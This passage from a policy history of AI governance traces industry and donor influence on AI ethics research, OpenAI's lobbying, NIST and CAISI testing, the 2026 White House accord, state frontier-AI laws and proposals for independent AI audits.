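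Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 commentaries on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had at least one author with a financial tie to the companies. They also found that at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent post at one of the companies. The exception was about finance and featured the heads of AI at four large banks. Organisers choose the questions and the speakers, so their ties are better evidence of influence than a grant received years earlier, though they do not show what other organisers would have done.

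Abdalla and Abdalla state that they cannot prove the technology companies' intent. Internal documents released in lawsuits showed the public what cigarette makers had been doing, but only decades later, and no comparable litigation had opened the technology companies' files. The closest equivalent was internal material leaked to Reuters, which reported in 2020 that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers and to consult policy and public relations staff on sensitive topics. This is direct evidence of control over research inside a company, and Abdalla and Abdalla infer from it that similar pressure may affect grants to outsiders. Google itself treated funding as a source of bias in 2017, when it dismissed a report on its payments to academics because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group behind it.

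Some early readers of the paper replied that peer review would catch any distortion. But medicine also had peer review while cigarette companies were paying for research, and reviewers judge only the papers they receive, so they cannot make up for questions that went unstudied for lack of money. Abdalla and Abdalla accept a stronger objection, that researchers often cannot study a company's systems without its permission, so an academic with no ties may know too little to criticise it well. They propose laws that would force companies to give outsiders access.

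"The Grey Hoodie Project" concedes that its comparison of big technology companies with tobacco companies is "polarizing and imperfect". Cigarettes kill their users, while the harm from a recommendation program is disputed, so a funded researcher who doubts the harm may be right. The paper discloses that co-author Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google and received money from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its funds from industry.

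### Philanthropic money

Donors also influence what researchers study, although they usually have no products that a regulator could restrict. Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, made the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes. It funded university research on the subject, including at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and paid for the launch of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019. It had also given money to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board.

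The case for these grants is that they paid for work the state needed and was not doing. CSET employed analysts who could explain the technology, and it translated Chinese policy documents for any official or journalist to consult. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and went to work in the White House in 2021. The state therefore already had some of this expertise, and Open Philanthropy gave people like Matheny the time and freedom to publish.

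The case against philanthropic funders is that a donor's priorities can become a field's priorities without any public decision, and with no voters, customers or shareholders in a position to object. Open Philanthropy cared most about catastrophe and security, so an analyst who wanted to study China's chip industry could find a well-funded post in Washington more easily than one who wanted to help people challenge a welfare agency's software.

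Other donors favoured near-term concerns. The MIT–Harvard fund paid for work on fairness and accountability, mostly with money from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, who also funds The Intercept, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. Donors thus funded both near-term and long-term work, and probably deepened the division between the two, since a researcher who applied to one donor had little reason to work on the other's problems. Neither kind of donor gave mainly to groups that wanted outright bans. Ochigame's colleagues suggested moving the Media Lab's support for the Partnership on AI to organisations that campaigned on algorithms in criminal justice, but this did not happen.

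Philanthropic money did not guarantee independence from companies either. Ochigame had told Ito that if tens of millions of dollars from donors did not let the lab take a bold position, he did not know what would. Ito kept meeting technology executives and asking them for funds.

There is as little evidence that donors changed policy as there is that companies did. The donor-funded CSET cannot have put China on the agenda, because American commentators were already treating China's AI plan as a challenge in 2017, more than a year before CSET opened. Its analysts could have affected how officials understood the subject later, but measuring that would require tracing particular recommendations to particular decisions and checking whether officials had heard the same advice elsewhere.

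### Did the call for measurement come from the laboratories?

At each of its early appearances before Congress, OpenAI asked the government to measure AI. If a laboratory set any part of the American agenda, measurement is a likely candidate, and the order of events is documented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | The White House charters a subcommittee to monitor AI in industry, research and government |
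| July 2016 | Academic computer scientists ask for ways to measure the effects of AI systems over time |
| October 2016 | The National Science and Technology Council recommends tracking milestones at home and abroad |
| November 2016 | OpenAI endorses the recommendation in the Senate and asks for contests and forecasting |
| April 2018 | OpenAI suggests NIST as the lead agency for measurement |
| June 2019 | OpenAI asks NIST to build an "AI Safety Testbed" |

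In 2016, Brockman built his requests on the White House's recommendation and did not claim the idea as his own. Officials had made monitoring part of the subcommittee's job in May, before the summer's workshops produced any advice. The academics who wrote in July belonged to the Computing Community Consortium and were concerned with AI's effects on a city or a hospital rather than its capabilities.

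The National Science and Technology Council credited several earlier projects, including the 2009 panel of AI researchers and a long-running study at Stanford. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had started both. He acted as a scientist, not a lobbyist, but a company employee had still helped to make AI forecasting respectable before any official took it up. Government agencies had also been measuring AI for years. DARPA had run contests for driverless cars, and Clark told Congress in 2018 that DARPA, IARPA and NIST were each already assessing some aspect of the technology. Michael Garris, a NIST scientist, had co-chaired the White House subcommittee two years before Clark proposed that NIST take the lead.

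So OpenAI did not originate the demand. The public record cannot rule out a private suggestion before May 2016, and people from companies attended the workshops that summer, where officials asked researchers which milestones to watch. But if a laboratory did plant the idea, it left no trace in the documents published that year.

OpenAI had more influence on what measurement should involve. In its comments to NIST, OpenAI (2019) asked for a computing cluster to test systems, a small robotics facility and a set of safety tests open to everyone, including industry. It also wanted a federal standard for forecasts about AI. A proper forecast would name an event whose outcome people could not later dispute, give a probability and set a date. NIST could then judge forecasters by their record, for example with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result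 (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. OpenAI's example was a 5% chance that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria before January 2020. He remained president, so the forecast scored 0.0025 (0.05²), whereas a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

OpenAI's proposals to NIST were useful, and they also served the company, which had set up a for-profit arm three months earlier. OpenAI expected several developers to want to sell large systems worldwide, and thought international standards could prepare regulators to accommodate them. A testbed open to industry would also have given companies a public facility for testing their own products. To show that the comments influenced the government, a historian would have to find a testbed or forecasting standard that NIST adopted and check who else had asked for it.

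### Lobbying then and now

American law requires federal lobbyists to register and report what their clients spend, but it does not count testimony to a congressional committee, or comments that an agency has publicly invited, as lobbying. OpenAI's best-documented approaches to the government between 2016 and 2019 were of these kinds. It testified, responded to the White House in 2016 and NIST in 2019, and appears with Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia on NITRD's list of those who commented on the federal research plan in 2018. Disclosed spending is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI reached officials in its early years, and a poor basis for comparing the 2010s with today. It also would not cover the Partnership on AI's work on bail in California. The Partnership told Congress that it was only a resource for policymakers, while its staff told members that there was "room to impact this legislation".

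Staffing is a better guide to how far companies steered the debate. In the 2010s OpenAI's contact with Washington depended on a few people, chiefly Brockman and Clark, who also had other jobs. Even then, OpenAI told NIST that its policy work was partly "advocacy for specific positions" on how governments should build up their own ability to make AI policy. In September 2026 Axios reported that the company was dividing the United States into regions. Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, would cover the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, would cover the Southeast. A third recruit, Thomas MacLellan, would handle state policy on cyber defence.

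OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism". The idea is that if several large states adopt similar rules, companies will follow them everywhere, creating a national standard without a vote in Congress. Axios reported that OpenAI had already influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York.

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described a second campaign, planned for the weeks after November's congressional elections. Lehane's team had been collecting proposals since August, partly to shape what candidates for president in 2028 would say about AI. One proposal was for mandatory safeguards, which Lehane called "speed limits", on the most powerful systems. Another was for state laws giving residents a say over new data centres, which OpenAI wanted people to call "AI compute campuses". Lehane said that a company could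 chase the moment or "seek to inform the moment via the power of ideas". OpenAI was openly trying to set an agenda, supply its vocabulary and obtain particular rules, whereas critics in the 2010s had needed leaks and private emails to argue that companies were doing anything similar.

Both OpenAI's staff and its policy requests have changed. Clark recommended shared norms in 2018, but in 2026 the company was asking for binding safeguards. That could reflect real alarm about its own models, or a wish to write the rules before less friendly legislators do. Ochigame's point about large firms also applies, since a company with regional policy teams can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor.

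Now that some states have AI laws, capture in Stigler's sense has become possible, and outsiders can look for it with better evidence than they had for the ethics debates. California and New York publish successive versions of their bills, so anyone can compare OpenAI's public requests with what legislators added or removed, and ask the sponsors why they made each change.

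## What later institutions took from the 2010s

The federal testing centre for AI, the state AI laws and the White House accord of 2026 all contain ideas that people had proposed in the 2010s, but this does not prove a connection. Legislators who require outside audits of AI developers, for example, may have borrowed the idea from company accounting without reading anything about AI.

Institutional inheritance means that a later body reuses an earlier one's people, text, mandate or method. Evidence of it may include the same names on two lists of staff or authors, or the same wording in two documents. A statute or an order may give new work to an existing agency, and people who use a method may say where they got it. Without such evidence, two bodies may have had the same idea independently.

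Congress took the U.S. legal definition of AI almost word for word from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* also describes how a system perceives its environment, abstracts its perceptions into models and uses them to suggest options, which the OECD's experts had also written. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the order's definition of the new term, which refers to the same section of the Code and so covers the same systems, including spam filters. The order also asks for a proposal for a new definition, so the OECD's wording may not last.

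### Measurement at NIST

In 2018 Clark suggested NIST as the lead agency for measuring AI. The executive order of February 2019 gave NIST the smaller job of planning the government's part in writing technical standards for AI, and NIST published its plan that August. In January 2021 the law that adopted the OECD's definition also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST circulated two drafts in 2022 and published the final version in January 2023. The framework divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A note in it cites the OECD as one source of its definition of an AI system.

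In November 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and the British government opened an institute of its own. The American institute tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that its core function had stayed largely the same. In May 2026 CAISI, which had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so it could test what the models were capable of.

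Later institutions also drew some of their staff from the AI safety and policy work of the 2010s. Paul Christiano, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five others, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Jade Leung, then at Oxford, and Elizabeth Barnes, then at OpenAI, were among the 59 people who wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Leung became chief technology officer of the British institute. Barnes later led the group that tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 to see whether it could act on its own. The group is now METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

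The inheritance is therefore well documented for the mandate and the people, but less so for the purpose. Clark wanted public measurement so that legislators could learn about AI without relying on people like him, and in 2026 the results became harder to see:

- In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on reviewing advanced models.
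- In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.
- In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews, which was confidential.
- In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the White House.

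By then the centre had changed its name again, this time to CAISSI, adding the words "Super Intelligence". AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent head. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the centre money and influence. OpenAI, which asked Congress for public measurement in 2016, 2018 and 2019, has urged the government to preserve the centre and increase its funding. But if nobody outside the executive branch and the companies can read the centre's findings, Congress has to rely on the laboratories' own accounts, much as it did in 2018.

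### Altman's two testimonies

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for much stricter rules than OpenAI's witnesses had sought in the 2010s. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said the government should consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. He wanted companies to test such models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. He also asked policymakers to consider international oversight and praised NIST's risk framework.

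Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether NIST should set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He still favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

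Commercial interest explains only part of the change. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by 2025, so a delay would have cost OpenAI more than before. But the company was already selling its models in 2023, and a licensing system might have protected it from new competitors. The politics had also changed, from a Biden administration that encouraged talk of safeguards to a Trump administration that made removing barriers to AI a priority. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was openly hostile to "European-style" rules. Altman seems to have asked for what the people in power were likely to offer, although two hearings are not much evidence of a pattern.

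The influence of earlier policy is clearer on the senators' side of the hearing. Cruz, who had chaired the 2016 hearing at which Brockman testified, told Congress to learn from how it had treated the early internet. He cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, President Clinton's trade policy and a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which he said had kept state laws from fragmenting the market. He proposed a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, modelled on that period. Thierer had to infer that the Obama and Trump administrations were applying the internet model to AI, but Cruz said explicitly that he was drawing on it.

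Cruz attributed America's growth in the late 1990s to these decisions and Europe's weaker growth largely to regulation. He credited shale oil and gas as well as technology for America's lead, and he did not try to separate the effect of light regulation from other differences between the two economies.

### From the pledges of 2023 to the accord of 2026

In July 2023, two months after Altman's first testimony, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models and to publish reports on what the models could and could not do.

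Brundage says his teams introduced both practices at OpenAI, one of the signatories, after he had co-led the 2018 report that recommended red teaming. His account explains how OpenAI adopted them, but it does not show that the other companies or the White House learned them from OpenAI, because security specialists were already using red teams widely.

In 2023, AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. These frameworks were more specific than Google's 2018 AI principles, since a test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold. But each company still chose its own thresholds and could revise them.

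On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies, or in OpenAI's case its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
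2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no technical standards for the auditors.

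The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Each company will write the standards it is audited against, and an auditor hired in December could wait a month for them. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

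Several signatories had been active in the 2010s. Musk paid for safety research grants in 2015, Dario Amodei of Anthropic co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and Sundar Pichai announced Google's principles. This is weak evidence that the accord drew on that earlier work, since the leaders of these companies would sign any agreement among them. The design could equally have come from finance, where banks and listed companies already combine internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord repeats Clark's 2018 argument that voluntary norms can come before law. Its signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations, but they did not say when or by what test.

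### Binding law

The older part of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems with a particular purpose, drew much of its content from the ethics guidelines of 2019. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators added a section on general-purpose models only after the release of ChatGPT. They did not fully join the two parts. For example, the Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written only for systems, so it is unclear how a developer should apply it to a model.

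The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that draws most on the guidelines. The newer rules have therefore taken effect before many of the older ones.

The Act does not explicitly require audits of how the leading laboratories test their models. Fortune reports that a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access. The Act lets providers carry out the required pre-sale assessment themselves for most high-risk systems, including those that decide on loans or welfare benefits, although Fortune describes this check as external. The 2019 guidelines also relied on companies to examine their own work.

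American states have passed laws that apply only to the most advanced developers.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
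| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers.

These laws come closest to Clark's sequence, in which companies agree on a norm and legislators then write it into law. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily for two years when California made them compulsory. But the norm dates from 2023, not from the ethical principles of the 2010s, and each company still writes its own framework. California can penalise a company for breaking its framework but has little say over whether the framework is strict enough. Brundage discussed the weaknesses of the California and New York laws on a Lawfare podcast in April 2026.

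SB 53 also inherited its definition of an AI model, which is close to the OECD's revised definition of 2023 and includes its reference to "explicit or implicit objectives". The Illinois audit duty is harder to trace. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois legislators could have taken the idea from that bill, from accounting or from the researchers who had proposed AI audits since 2020.

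President Trump has signed an order meant to discourage states from regulating AI. His administration argued that one federal standard would be easier for companies to follow than many state laws, but by January 2026 it had not proposed such a standard. Cruz made a similar case for a single market, based on the internet tax moratorium. Congress passed that moratorium, whereas the limits on state AI laws came first from the president.

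### The Global Partnership and the OECD

In 2018 President Macron wanted an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. At that year's G7 summit, he and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced the project that became the Global Partnership on AI, and 15 founding members launched it in June 2020. Experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data, the future of work, and innovation. Centres in Montreal and Paris each supported two of the groups. The partnership gave governments research and advice but could not make rules.

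The founding members of the Global Partnership on AI stated that they shared the values in the OECD's Recommendation, and the OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat from the beginning. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI and kept the partnership's name. This probably reduced duplication, since many of the same governments had been paying for two bodies with similar tasks. It also moved the partnership further from Macron's original idea of an independent scientific panel, because the OECD is an organisation of member governments.

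A later project resembles his proposal more closely. After the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Yoshua Bengio led an international report on what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI, with advisers nominated by 30 countries. Bengio had held one of Canada's AI chairs and co-chaired the partnership's group on responsible AI, so he links the report to those earlier institutions. The report reviews evidence as the climate panel does, but the group that writes it has no treaty or permanent organisation behind it.

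The same official may promote different policies at different times. In May 2020 Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, announced that the United States would join the Global Partnership. In February 2026 he led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit as director of the White House science office. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he spoke there about rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

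### The second generation of national strategies

Faveri and Bhasin found that by the end of 2025, 95 countries had a national AI strategy, 30 were preparing their first, and another five had called for one. Most major economies had updated their strategies or were updating them. The new versions still promote research and economic growth, but they give more weight to computing power, safety frameworks, training and "sovereign data" (data that a country keeps under its own control).

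Canada's AI spending shifted from researchers towards computing power. In 2017 its government committed C$125 million, mostly for researchers. In the 2024 budget it announced C$2 billion for computing power, 16 times as much, and C$50 million for an AI safety institute. CIFAR, which the government had chosen to run the 2017 strategy, inherited a mandate under the new one and now runs a research programme for the institute.

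The British government again asked an outsider for recommendations, this time the investor Matt Clifford. His January 2025 plan called for a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030 and for a National Data Library. The library's aim is similar to that of the "data trusts" that Hall and Pesenti proposed in 2017, though the idea may not have come from their proposal.

GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* lists the American plan's three themes: faster private innovation, infrastructure, and leadership in AI policy and security. The 2019 order also covered research, standards and American leadership, but infrastructure now has its own theme. Faveri and Bhasin write that the EU's 2025 regional strategy developed from its 2018 Coordinated Plan.

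The new emphasis partly reflects changes in how developers build AI. In 2017 a government could attract a few good researchers and expect results, but by 2025 training an advanced model also took many expensive chips. Governments that depend on foreign chips and data centres also worry about losing access to them, which makes it easier to ask a finance ministry for C$2 billion than for a review of how public offices use AI.

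Faveri and Bhasin draw two lessons for officials. First, they argue that governments have less room to find their own solutions as the goals and principles in national strategies become more alike. Second, they warn that a government that writes about ethics without acting on it may lose public trust. The first lesson depends on how much agreement on paper limits what governments do, and the experience of the 2010s suggests that the effect is very small. Almost every strategy mentioned ethics, for example, but governments still took very different positions on law.

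### The case for independent auditors

The best-documented example of later institutions drawing on the 2010s is the present campaign for AI audits, which grew out of the dispute over ethical principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* came out a year after some of its authors held a workshop, in April 2019, on how to check AI developers' claims about their systems. The report lists OpenAI as an affiliation for ten authors, including Brundage, Clark and Askell.

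Brundage and colleagues called principles "only a first step" and acknowledged that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own. They compared AI with aviation, arguing that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technical practices that support safety, not because manufacturers advertise it. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, a stated error rate for each group of users can be checked, unlike a promise to be fair.

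The first of the report's ten recommendations cautiously asked a coalition of interested groups to set up a task force to study how to conduct and pay for outside audits. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), which Brundage co-wrote, returned to the idea. An auditor would see information that a company could not publish, such as users' private data, and then confirm the company's claims or release a summary. Using an auditor could also reduce legal risk, because competitors who deal directly with one another over safety may face problems under competition law.

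Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a full system for the audits that Brundage's institute, AVERI, campaigns for. The paper has 48 authors, seven of whom had also worked on the 2020 report. Auditors would have access to confidential information, and their work would extend to models that a company uses only internally. The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

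- Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which outsiders test models with limited access. The authors recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. It is the near-term goal for the leading companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which might be enough to support a treaty.

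Brundage, who led both the 2020 report and AVERI, connected the two himself when he announced the institute. He pointed readers to the report for "clues" to AVERI's purpose and recalled that the report had linked audits to the problem of an AI arms race. If rival developers can check that others are following the same rules, each has less reason to cut corners.

Brundage also drew lessons from his time at OpenAI, telling Fortune that companies "kind of write their own rules" because nobody forces them to work with outside experts. In 2024 he wrote that he had changed his mind about forecasting. He had once told effective altruists that predicting when AI would reach a given capability was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many good policies did not depend on the date. He now thought that most policymakers would not act unless they saw a problem as urgent, so someone had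 to explain credibly how fast AI was improving. OpenAI's requests for measurement in the 2010s had rested on a similar belief.

Brundage also used AI systems to help compare how closely outsiders had examined different technologies over time. Scrutiny tended either to jump after an accident that killed many people or to grow slowly over decades. The method was informal, and he warned readers not to rely on the details. But if the pattern is right, AI companies could take a very long time to accept strict audits voluntarily.

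The campaign has awkward ties of its own. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a two-year target of $13 million. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would gain from a market for AI audits. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered it free use of their models. AVERI says that no donor provides most of its money, and it does not plan to sell audits widely, so its interest is less direct than an auditor's would be. Its target of $6.5 million a year is about two-thirds of what the federal government spends on CAISSI, and private donors are again paying for much of the expertise that Clark wanted the state to have.

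The most important objection is that companies would choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and it contributed to the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors.

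The accord of September 2026 includes none of these safeguards. It requires an "independent" auditor but does not define independence or specify what the auditor may see or publish. In January Brundage warned against auditors producing large numbers of poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. The companies have until the end of December to hire theirs. Hiring an auditor is still progress compared with the ethics boards of the 2010s, because an auditor's job is to check whether particular controls work.

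### Did AI governance begin in 2022?

Some accounts leave out the 2010s. In *That Untravell'd World*, the June 2026 essay announcing his move to OpenAI, Ball dated the first phase of AI governance "from about November 2022", when ChatGPT appeared, "until late 2025 or early 2026". He called that phase "easy mode" and predicted more politics and higher stakes to come.

Ball is one of the best-placed people to judge, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* calls him the primary author of the AI Action Plan. But he was writing a short career announcement, not a history, and he may have meant only the governance of the most advanced models.

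On that narrower reading he is largely right. The safety institutes, the published frameworks, the EU's rules on models and the state laws all came after ChatGPT. Before it, hardly any government regulated companies according to how capable their models were. In 2016 Bill Hibbard asked the White House to require developers of advanced systems to disclose them, but nothing came of it, and no state acted on such an idea for almost a decade.

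AI governance in general began well before 2022. The OECD's principles date from 2019, Congress defined AI and gave NIST its task in January 2021, and the EU proposed its AI Act that April. Later texts and mandates derive from these measures. Ball's own work also has roots in this earlier period. He co-wrote the 2026 paper on audits and advises AVERI, whose main proposal first appeared in 2020.

The starting date also affects which lessons people draw. Someone who starts in 2022 sees companies promising safety tests, publishing frameworks and then accepting some binding rules, and could conclude that voluntary commitments lead to law fairly quickly. Starting in 2016 adds DeepMind's secret ethics board, Google's abandoned council and a weapons pledge that Google deleted after seven years. These cases better show what may happen to a commitment when it becomes hard to keep.

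The two periods are most alike in the role of the laboratories. Ball wrote that he was joining OpenAI partly because the laboratories would shape some of the most important decisions about governing advanced AI, and might make some of them outright. In 2017 Calo had warned that talk of "governance" would pass the state's responsibilities to a handful of companies. Ball expects much the same outcome, but sees it as a reason to work inside a laboratory.
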